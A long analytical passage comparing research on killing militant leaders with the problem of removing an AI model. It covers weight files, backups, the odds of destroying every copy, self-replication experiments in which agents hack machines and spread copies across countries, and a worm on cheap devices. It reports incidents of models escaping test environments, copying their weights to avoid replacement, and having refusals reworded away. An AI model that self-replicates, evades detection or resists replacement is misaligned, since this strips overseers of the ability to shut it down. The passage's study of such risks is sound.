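Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, applied the same idea to American drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2004 and 2015. She compared fifteen strikes that killed a leader with thirty that missed, across thirteen groups including al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 per cent.

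Rigterink was strict about who counted as a leader. Reports described the target as a leader in 137 strikes, but Stanford University's independent profiles of militant groups supported that description in only about a third of them. She suspects that officials exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. If so, claims that strikes have removed dozens of leaders deserve some scepticism.

She thinks the most likely explanation is that leaders lose control of their followers. Leaders often want less violence than their followers, because they worry about losing public support. A new leader has less authority and may avoid meetings and telephones for fear of being targeted next. Loss of control should lead to more of the attacks that leaders dislike, and attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks both rose. Groups also fought among themselves and split more often. Revenge may have played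 some part, since attacks on military targets increased too.

Max Abrahms, a political scientist who has studied several of these conflicts, told the Associated Press (2026) that violence against civilians also rose sharply after targeted killings in Afghanistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories.

Johnston's and Rigterink's results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studied different conditions. Johnston studied insurgencies that were usually fighting a government with an army on the ground, and he recommends decapitation as one part of a wider campaign. In the tribal areas that Rigterink studied, a foreign power was firing missiles into a region that the Pakistani state only partly controlled, and nobody was consistently ready to exploit the confusion after a leader's death. All four operations in the table are closer to Rigterink's cases in that respect, because the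 attacker's forces either left at once or were never on the ground. But her result is based on only fifteen hits, all in one region, and could easily change with more data.

### Why the authors still disagree

In *Article Review 15*, Jordan (2012) praised Price's and Johnston's studies but was persuaded by neither. Her reply shows that some of the disagreement is about which question to ask.

Jordan, Price, Johnston and Rigterink define success differently. Jordan measures whether the group soon collapses, Price whether it ends sooner than it otherwise would, Johnston whether the war ends that year, and Rigterink how many attacks follow in the next few months. Jordan points out that only about 30 per cent of Price's decapitated groups ended within two years, and that if a group disappears ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused it. Her objection is fair for the slower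 cases, though her own two-year test would miss a group that the loss crippled but did not destroy.

Price and Jordan studied terrorist groups, while Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians. Jordan suspects that a single leader may matter more in an insurgency.

Jordan and Price agree that decapitation has much less effect on groups more than twenty years old. Johnston found that its effect may be larger in longer campaigns, perhaps because the loss breaks the morale of tired fighters. Jordan replies that Johnston only separated campaigns shorter than ten years from longer ones, so his results would not show a drop after twenty.

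Size and bureaucracy are harder to measure. Jordan found that large groups survive better, but Price, who sorted groups into four broad size bands, found no difference. Price measured structure by whether a group had one leader or several, and he admits that this measure is weak. Jordan objects that he treats all terrorist groups as dependent on a charismatic figure, although many keep records and follow rules. She cites captured papers showing that al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was fairly bureaucratic.

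Jordan's main objection to Johnston is that failed attempts are the wrong comparison for policymakers, who need to know how groups fare when nobody attacks their leaders. She is right about the policy question. But Johnston's design is much better than hers for the narrower question of whether losing the leader matters, because groups whose leaders nobody tried to remove differ from the others in too many ways.

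None of these studies measured whether the successor was worse at the job. *Commanders of the Mujahideen* (Amjad, Berlin and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset on individual jihadist leaders that could help researchers test this.

### Hamas and Hezbollah since 2023

Hamas was used to losing leaders before the war in Gaza. Jordan's book records 81 occasions on which Israel killed or arrested Hamas's top or senior figures. In July 2024 an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the group's overall leader, whom many saw as a relative moderate. Yahya Sinwar, the main planner of the attack of 7 October 2023, succeeded him.

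After Israeli troops killed Sinwar in October 2024, his brother Muhammad led Hamas in Gaza until an Israeli strike killed him in May 2025. Weeks later Hamas had still not acknowledged his death, consistent with the policy of secrecy described in Long War Journal's *Who will replace Muhammad Sinwar as the leader of Hamas in Gaza?* (2025). In May 2026 Israel killed the group's military chief, Izz al-Din al-Haddad, and about ten days later his successor, Mohammed Odeh. Khdour (2026), a researcher at the conflict monitor ACLED, sees the killings as proof of Israel's reach but not as a sign that Hamas is close to giving in.

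*The Strategy of Targeted Killing Against Terrorism*, from the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism, draws a similar distinction. The killings probably weakened Hamas's command and perhaps its military effectiveness, but they did not change its will to fight. This is roughly what Jordan's theory predicts for an old group with a bureaucracy and local support. But Israel also destroyed most of Gaza while it was killing these men, so nobody can say how much of the weakening came from the loss of leaders.

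Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, is a harder case for Jordan's argument. It was about forty years old, large, religious and highly organised, and it ran schools and hospitals. Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on 27 September 2024 and his expected successor a week later. Hezbollah took until 29 October to appoint Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader. In late November it accepted a ceasefire on terms that Nasrallah would probably have refused.

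Soon after the killing, Lawfare suggested that Hezbollah had lost so many senior people within weeks that it no longer had the resilience of a mature organisation. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Day After Nasrallah* also doubted that the older research applied. A bureaucracy can easily replace one person because trained deputies are waiting, but if an attacker kills the deputies as well, there may be nobody suitable to promote.

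Other analyses put less weight on the killings. A study in Small Wars Journal attributes Hezbollah's decline mainly to weaknesses in its own structure, and AlBadawi (2025), in *Hezbollah's Military Setback*, stresses its dependence on outside support. The overthrow of Hezbollah's ally Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024, which Israeli strikes on Beirut did not cause, cut the group's main supply route from Iran.

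Hezbollah nevertheless survived. Nasrallah's killing failed by Jordan's definition, though few Israeli generals would agree. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) describes Hezbollah under Qassem as short of money and at odds with the Lebanese state. It also observes that the continuing fighting and the presence of Israeli troops in the south give Hezbollah a ready justification for keeping its weapons.

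### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden and after Zawahiri

Al-Qaeda has lost two leaders to American operations, and the successions were very different. In 2011 Zawahiri, the long-serving deputy, took over after about six weeks without a serious contest.

He was slower to establish authority over the branches, the regional groups that had sworn allegiance to al-Qaeda's leader. In 2013 he ordered the head of the Iraqi branch, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, to stay out of Syria. Baghdadi refused, and early in 2014 al-Qaeda disowned his group, which then became the Islamic State and drew recruits and money away from al-Qaeda. The Syrian branch publicly broke its ties with al-Qaeda in 2016.

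That looks like the loss of control that Rigterink describes. It also fits *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022), which found that alliances between militant groups are more likely to end when one of them loses its leader, especially if that leader was the founder. But the same branch had ignored al-Qaeda's orders to stop beheading prisoners while bin Laden was alive, so the split might have happened anyway.

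Best and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda changed from a centralised organisation into an increasingly fragmented one while Zawahiri led it. The Americans kept killing his subordinates, including his deputy Abu Yahya al-Libi in 2012. By 2022 few of bin Laden's old colleagues were left to take over.

After the strike in Kabul, al-Qaeda named no successor to Zawahiri. The UN's sanctions monitors reported in February 2023 that most governments believed Sayf al-Adl, an Egyptian veteran, was now in charge. They said al-Qaeda had not announced a leader because the Taliban did not want to admit that Zawahiri had died in their capital, and because al-Adl was living in Iran, whose Shia government many of al-Qaeda's Sunni supporters detest. Almost three years later, the monitors were still calling him the de facto leader.

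This was awkward for an organisation whose branches swear loyalty to a named person. The strike therefore did better on the replacement condition than the 2011 raid, although much of that was due to the earlier killings and to where al-Adl happened to live.

Al-Qaeda's branches kept operating after a US drone strike killed its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in 2022. In 2025 al-Shabaab, the Somali branch, retook territory in central Somalia, and JNIM, the Sahel branch, blockaded fuel supplies to Mali's capital. Both raise their own money and choose their own targets, so they had little need of him.

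Price's formula predicts little effect from killing Zawahiri. Counting from al-Qaeda's first attack, usually dated to December 1992, the multiplier is a little over two at bin Laden's death and almost exactly one, meaning no effect, at Zawahiri's. An average across 207 groups cannot establish the effect on any one of them, but Jordan's forecast that al-Qaeda would outlive bin Laden has also held up.

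The centre of the organisation did decline, as the UN monitors found. By the summer of 2026 it had endured rivalry with the Islamic State, the restrictions the Taliban place on their guests, and fifteen years of losses among its commanders. The deaths of bin Laden and Zawahiri probably contributed, but it is impossible to say how much.

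## Why removing one copy of an AI leaves the others

Al-Qaeda's central organisation declined partly because the United States kept killing commanders with decades of experience. An AI model also takes a lot of time and money to produce, but anyone who has its file can make a copy that works exactly as well. An attacker who wants to remove the model must therefore first decide what to target.

### What there is to remove

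Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. They keep the weights in a file, which does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of a machine with suitable processors and software. A stored file is a dormant copy of the model, and a model executing on a machine is a running copy. One file can start any number of running copies.

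To carry out tasks on a computer by itself, a model also needs a harness, an ordinary program that turns the model's output into commands and feeds back the results. Harnesses are small, and several are free to download. The machines that run the model need electricity and a network connection, and a large installation needs technicians. Only the technicians resemble Eichmann or bin Laden as targets, and seizing a technician does not delete any copy of the model.

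A weight file's size is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the space each takes up. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 30 billion parameters is about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The largest models are far bigger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them.

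| Parameters | File at 16 bits | Time to copy at one gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte processors needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 1 |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 8 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 4 |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 22 hours | 125 |

A very large model is easy to store but hard to run. A model of ten thousand gigabytes fits on a single large hard disk, but running one copy takes more than a hundred specialised processors wired together. Developers can reduce both the storage and the number of processors needed by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

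A running copy builds up a record of its task that is separate from its weights and may include plans, notes and passwords. A strike that stops the machine destroys this record unless someone has saved it elsewhere, though another copy can usually start the task again.

### Taking a copy without taking it away

When Israeli agents flew Eichmann out of Argentina, Israel gained sole custody of him. An agent who copies an AI's weight file leaves the original in place, and the host state can go on using it. To gain sole custody, the attacker would also have to delete the file from every server that runs it, every backup, and every machine to which anyone has sent it.

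Seizing the disks that hold an AI's weights deprives the host of those disks. But organisations keep backups so that they can recover from fires and broken equipment, and they can use those backups to recover from a raid. Seizing weights is closer to espionage than to abduction, because the attacker can use or study the model, but the host can restore what it lost.

Reparation would be just as difficult. Argentina demanded Eichmann's return, and Israel could have met the demand by flying him back. But a state that returns a stolen file of an AI's weights may have kept a copy, and the victim has no reliable way to check. This would make it very hard to apply the rule from the Chorzów Factory case that reparation should restore the earlier situation.

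### One body, within reach

Removing a person prevents harm only if the target is one body in one place, the attacker can find and reach them, their removal ends their activity, and a replacement is slow to arrive or worse at the job. There is no public record of a state raiding another to remove an AI model, so applying these conditions to AI models means inferring from how the software works.

A model might exist in only one place for a short time after training, but a developer that has spent a fortune on it is unlikely to leave it without a backup. Companies also run many copies of a popular model at once on different machines. A single running copy can be spread across several machines, and the largest models have to be. Destroying one of those machines may stop that copy, but the operators can load the model again from its saved file if they have other machines.

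An attacker may know exactly where an AI is running and have no idea where its backups are. A large running copy is easy to find because its machines draw a lot of power and somebody had to buy them. A backup on a disk in a safe is close to impossible to find. US intelligence traced bin Laden through his courier and spotted Zawahiri on his balcony, but those methods would not work on a disk, which needs no courier and can stay out of sight.

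Destroying a machine ends the activity of the copy on it, more reliably than prison ended Öcalan's. But the other copies will keep running, and programs that the destroyed copy started on other machines may too.

### Replacement without a succession

An organisation that loses its leader has to agree on a successor, who then has to learn the job and win people's loyalty, as Zawahiri had to with al-Qaeda's branches. Identical copies of an AI don't need this process, because they have the same abilities and tendencies from the start. To replace a lost copy, someone only has to load the model file again or send the work to a copy that is already running.

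The research on decapitation therefore gives little guidance on removing a copy of an AI. Price thought leaders were worth removing if they were both important and hard to replace, but a model can be very important and still be easy to replace. Killing deputies as well as the leader, as Israel did to Hezbollah, can work because experienced deputies are scarce, whereas a spare copy of a model needs only storage.

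Copies with the same weights can still have different records, and a new copy without its predecessor's notes has to start from the beginning. If the notes survive, the new copy may do better than its predecessor. Anthropic, an American AI company, tested small models that left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, their success rate at setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

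An attacker would do more damage by destroying one copy if it directed all the others and was the only one with their passwords. Its loss might then cause disorder like that Rigterink found in militant groups after a leader's death. A careful operator would avoid this by storing the passwords in more than one place.

The replacement condition could also hold if the attacker destroyed every copy. The host would have to train the model again, which would take a lot of time and compute, or settle for a weaker one that anybody can download.

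### The odds of destroying every copy

Suppose *n* copies exist and an attack destroys each with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the attack destroys all of them with probability *p^n*. If *p* is 0.95, the chance of destroying them all is 95 per cent with one copy, 60 per cent with ten and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of an AI's hundred copies, an attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of success against each one. Operations against people have succeeded far less often. Johnston found that raids removed insurgent leaders in 64 per cent of attempts, and at that rate the chance of ten successes in ten attempts is about 1 per cent.

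If an attack has a probability *p* of 0.95 of removing each of a hundred copies, five survive on average. Losing 95 of its 100 commanders would ruin almost any militant group, but each surviving weight file is a complete copy of the AI.

These figures assume that the attacker knows where every copy is. If it finds each copy with probability 0.9 and destroys each one it finds with probability 0.95, then *p* falls to 0.855 and the chance of eliminating ten copies drops from 60 to 21 per cent. If even one copy is certain to stay hidden, the chance is zero. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the attacker cannot count the copies of those models. The attacker also cannot confirm that it has destroyed every copy, because a search that finds no more files may have missed some.

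The surviving copies can also multiply. If five survive and their number doubles every three days, there will be a hundred in about thirteen days. To keep the number from growing, the attacker has to remove half of the copies each time it doubles. Growth slows anyway when the copies run out of machines they can use.

The copies may not fail independently, which can help the attacker. They may be in one building, depend on one cloud account, or run software with the same flaw. Copies with identical weights also tend to respond alike to the same input, so a message that makes one stop might stop the rest. Suppose the attacker has a probability *s* of finding a flaw that disables every running copy, and otherwise has to deal with them one by one. Its chance of disabling them all is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*p^n*. With *s* at 0.3 and a hundred copies, that is about 30 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

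An attacker facing many copies gains much more from looking for a weakness they all share than from striking each one more accurately. But a dormant copy on an unplugged disk receives no messages, and its owner may be able to repair the flaw before loading it. The attacker also loses surprise after the first strike, and whoever guards the remaining copies will probably move them.

### Palisade's replication experiments

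Removing one copy of an AI leaves the others, whether people or an AI made them. Researchers call it self-replication when an AI agent places a working copy of a model on another machine and starts it there. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested the skills this requires separately, including whether an agent can deploy copies across a network of machines. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has tested the whole sequence.

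*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Palisade told an agent to break into another machine, put a model and its harness there, and start it. Palisade counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but those researchers had given it access to the target.

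| Model doing the copying | Whose weights it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% |

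The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models. Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own, which their developers keep on company servers. The results therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, and do not show that Claude could escape from Anthropic or GPT from OpenAI.

Refusals were common. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7 per cent of all its attempts. But rewording the instruction could often get round a refusal, and people can retrain a published model to stop refusing.

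The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It put a copy of itself on a machine in the United States, that copy put another in Finland, and the Finnish copy put one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers ended the test. A government trying to destroy all four copies by force would have had to act in four countries, with or without their consent.

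The chain was less reliable than this one run suggests. Air and colleagues repeated the process many times with the larger Qwen model on simulated machines, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals.

In some attempts the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of taking the file from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this to the agent, which worked out for itself that the weights were available there. Destroying the machine that an AI came from achieves very little if the same file is on a public website.

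Palisade deliberately made the targets easy to attack, giving each one weakness and none of the layers of defence that a company would normally have. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and every target had the specialised processors that the model needed. Few machines on the internet have these processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test that step.

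In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist O'Reilly pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knew, nobody had done it "in the wild" with a language model running on the captured machine. He was right to distinguish laboratory results from what happens on the internet, but the experiments show that an agent that has got into a suitable machine can often finish copying itself there.

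### Small models on cheap devices

Data-centre processors are scarce, so Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied whether a model could spread without them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* covers small models and poorly secured household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

They first checked whether such hardware could run a model. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across fifteen Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the whole model, but together the boxes ran it slowly. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware.

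The researchers then built a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of them. This worm used an AI model to decide what to do. With GLM-5.2, a larger model published by the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

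Zhou and Freeman forecast from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small models that replicate might be possible soon after. The researchers expected the number of copies to take days to double, which is slow for a worm, but thought the spread would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off.

Outsiders criticised the test. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", objecting that Anthropic's own software had launched the worm, that the researchers had told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

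Kurtzer is right that the test shows little about how an AI would get into real devices. His objection weakens the forecast less, because the forecast depends on how fast small models improve. But a model that catches up on a simplified test may still fail on devices that people maintain and defend, which is a separate weakness in the forecast.

### Whether any AI has sustained itself

There is no public evidence that an AI has yet kept itself running outside human control. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and broken into other people's systems. He classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

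His main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company was testing its models' hacking ability when they got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the test environment was extremely lax. Misra's explanation of the cause is fair, but it does not make the break-in less serious for Hugging Face.

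Later in October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a malicious agent was looking for exposed language models and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns money for somebody, so the most likely explanation is that a criminal was using the agent as a new tool. Still, the report is a good reason not to insist that no escaped AI exists, since a successful escape might not be discovered for some time.

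An AI that could replicate would also need a reason to do so. In experiments, some models have tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers meant to replace them. According to Air and colleagues, the British institute has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, even though the models' measured ability to do so rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A person's instruction would be reason enough, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worry more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting on its own.

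### The sceptics' case, and the replies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Many security specialists thought this far-fetched, objecting mainly on grounds of size, compute and visibility.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay it was "completely unrealistic" that a model could replicate on other systems, so that people would shut it down in one place while it was "popping up over in Russia". The smartest current models need massive data centres, he said, and very few places in the world could host them. He said fears of an AI takeover would be more realistic if a model could replicate this way.

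Compute also costs money, as Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost, while an AI swarm also needs a model and the compute to run it, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, and a swarm that uses a published model needs somebody to pay for the machines.

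Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed that Anthropic had run a small model on cheap television boxes. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he said that this "does not a security crisis make" and called the study an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see the power of AI, though the study's results were mostly about other companies' models.

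Defenders could also detect replication in principle, as Air and colleagues agree. Each copy of the larger Qwen model required moving about 119 gigabytes, roughly half the model's size at 16 bits, and then running processors hard on a machine that may have been idle before.

They reply that companies working with AI move large models every day, so the traffic may not stand out. Each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intruder. That comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because the ten days cover intruders of all kinds, most of whom probably do not move files that large.

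Thickstun's objection is strong against the largest models and much weaker against small ones. The 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's chain ran on a single processor that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. But a model small enough to hide is also less capable, and companies and governments can use much larger models to hunt for it.

Stolen computing power would weaken the constraint Lee describes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its model on the processors of machines it has taken over. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, suggests that an AI could also obtain machines from a cloud company, either by paying for them itself or by running unnoticed on machines that other people pay for.

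Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, is troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise ways into devices, even though Anthropic tested it under controlled conditions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the incidents of 2026 make the possibility reasonable to consider, but she warns against treating it as a prediction. She said the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

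The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026) reports the view of Palisade's director, given when the nonprofit published its study, that the world is approaching a point where no one can shut down a rogue AI. The experiments do not support that claim for the most capable models, which still depend on a few large installations. The sceptics' case is weaker for small models, where it depends on obstacles that are shrinking as the models improve.

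### What a host state adds

Nearly all of these objections concern an AI that has to find its own machines, and most would no longer apply if a government sheltered it. Thickstun came close to this point when he mentioned Russia, but he was imagining copies that spread there by themselves. No government is known to have protected an AI from another state that was trying to remove it, so the rest of this argument is inference.

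The host state could supply compute from its own data centres, or order companies on its territory to provide it. The AI would then not need to steal processors or earn money. Lee expects the AI's commercial provider to cut it off, but here that provider would answer to the government protecting the AI. The AI would also not have to stay small to hide, because a state with enough processors could run a very large model.

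A government running an AI on its own machines could also keep the operation secret. Large transfers between those machines would cross networks it controls, and it could tell its companies and police not to report them. But if the secret came out, the government could hardly claim not to have known, as the Taliban did about Zawahiri.

Backups would be a host's best protection against losing the AI. It could keep weight files on offline disks at several military bases, with an ally, or in its embassies, which foreign governments may not enter without permission. Each backup would cost very little and lower the chance of every copy being destroyed. Sheltering bin Laden was risky partly because he could not be copied, so one successful raid was enough to end it.

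A host state also gives the attacker some advantages. The data centres that run a very large model are few and hard to hide, although attacking them raises other problems. Outsiders can negotiate with the host, threaten it or reward it. The host can at least switch off the running copies if it has kept control of them, whereas no government can order a worm on a million television boxes to stop.

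If a worm spread copies of the AI to household devices in forty countries without their governments' knowledge, most of those governments would probably want help removing them, and their consent would settle the question of sovereignty. A state that hosted the AI deliberately would refuse. Even if the attacker could then satisfy the "unwilling or unable" test, it would find it hard to show that a raid was necessary for self-defence when it expected backups to survive and the threat could resume soon afterwards.

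### What a seizure could still yield

A raid that cannot remove a model might still recover useful information, as the bin Laden raid did when it recovered his papers. A seized AI installation could contain the instructions people gave the model, logs of its actions, its notes, payment records, and the addresses of other machines it used. These could reveal whether the host government was directing the model or had lost control of it, which outsiders would otherwise find very hard to judge.

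The records could also identify the people who used the AI to commit a crime. A court can try those people, though not a weight file. If the raiders also brought them back, courts would again face the old disputes about abducted defendants.

With the weights, the attacker could run and study its own copy. In the arithmetic above, that raises *s*, the chance of finding a weakness that all running copies share. This could be worth more than destroying any number of machines if a government had kept the model secret, but it would be worth little for a published model unless the host had modified it.

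An attacker would have to act quickly and carefully to recover anything from the seized machines. Cutting the power erases the working memory of a running copy, and a competent operator encrypts its disks. A visible raid also alerts the host, which can then change its passwords and move its backups, but the host may not notice someone copying the files over a network. Sending people in makes most sense when the machines have no outside connection.

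## What attacks on data centres can and cannot do

An AI is easy to copy, but the machines that run it are expensive and hard to move, so an attacker might do better to attack the machines. The best evidence so far of what such attacks would achieve comes from Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to other organisations. Iran's target was a cloud service rather than an AI, but companies run many AI systems on machines of this kind.

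### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the rest. Customers who want protection from such failures run their software in several zones at once. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones.

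On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of the UAE zones and caused a fire, according to AWS's public log (2026). The fire brigade cut the power, including the generators. About seventeen hours later a second UAE zone lost power, and so did a zone in Bahrain. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had come down near its site in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

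Losing the second UAE zone did far more harm than losing the first. Amazon's main storage service, S3, can survive losing a whole zone, and it worked normally through the first day. After the second zone failed, customers often got errors saving or reading files, and nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the region. Machines already running in the third zone mostly kept running. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* cites reports that people in the UAE could not use banking and food-delivery apps.

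By 3 March engineers had changed the software so that customers could save and read new files, but many older files were on machines that had no power. AWS had at first expected to recover within hours, but on 30 April it said repairs in both countries would take several months. By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, and the whole region there was unavailable.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. In mid-November AWS still listed more than a hundred services in the UAE as affected, including Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models.

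### What redundancy saved

Engineers design zones with accidents in mind. Suppose each of three zones has one chance in a thousand of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about three in a million, which works out to about once in nine hundred years. But failures in a war are not independent, because one attacker can hit several zones. The two UAE zones failed within a day of each other.

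Moving to a distant region gave customers better protection. AWS says that most of its UAE customers resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Most customers in Bahrain moved out between the first zone's failure in March and the second's in April. Some customers permanently lost data because they had kept their only copy in an affected zone.

Customers could not always move to other machines quickly. Even on the first day, extra demand in the surviving UAE zones meant that they might have to wait longer for a machine or accept a different type. A developer that lost a building full of specialised AI processors would probably find them harder to replace than ordinary servers.

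### Slowing an AI, ending an installation and eliminating every copy

Attackers could target machines to slow an AI by cutting its compute, to shut down one known installation, or to eliminate every copy. The Gulf strikes suggest that some of these goals are much harder to achieve than others.

Slowing an AI is the easiest goal to achieve by attacking data centres. A few drones, each far cheaper than the building it hit, took most of two cloud regions out of reliable service for more than half a year. How much that would slow an AI depends on what other compute its operator has. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that AWS has more than 900 data centres, and *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026 alone. A company of that size can absorb the loss of three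 sites, but a small country could not absorb the loss of its only large AI data centre.

An attacker can also shut down a known installation, which would stop every copy running there. This may take more than one strike, as it did in Bahrain.

The strikes did not come close to the third aim, and Iran was not attempting it. An AI's operator could reload the weights from remote backups, as AWS's customers did with their data, unless it had kept every copy in the buildings that were hit.

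### When a data centre is a military target

The law of armed conflict governed Iran's strikes whether or not Iran had any right to start them. Under that law, an attacker may aim only at people and things that count as military. A building counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

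The lawyers writing in Just Security conclude that a data centre meets the test if armed forces use it, or are going to use it, to store intelligence, plan operations or run military AI. The particular building must serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. It is also not enough that engineers once trained a military model there, if the model now runs somewhere else. This would rule out bombing the place where an AI was made just because the AI later became dangerous.

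The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian if there is doubt about its use. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the lawyers point out that an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

No public evidence shows that any military was using the three sites, so Just Security gives no final verdict. Moffet and Travers, two legal scholars at Queen's University Belfast, conclude that the strikes were probably war crimes. Their conclusion fits the public evidence better because the presumption of civilian use counts against Iran, although Iran may have had intelligence it did not publish. But their claim that attacks on data centres are "generally prohibited" is too broad, since they accept that military use can make a data centre a lawful target.

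### Harm to the other users

A data centre that is a lawful target may also hold civilian data. An attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to a shared building. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one military objective, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would expect the attacker to use a narrower method if one is feasible, such as hacking the military servers.

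On both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, for example if a hospital loses the systems it needs to treat patients. The attacker need not count inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of civilian data counts by itself. In practice, an attacker may be unable to estimate these harms well, because cloud companies seldom reveal which services run in which building.

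Just Security notes that destroying one data centre brings little military advantage if the enemy has the same data elsewhere. So the more copies of an AI there are, the less civilian harm an attacker can justify to destroy one. The argument is weaker if the aim is to take away scarce compute, since a backup does not replace lost processors.

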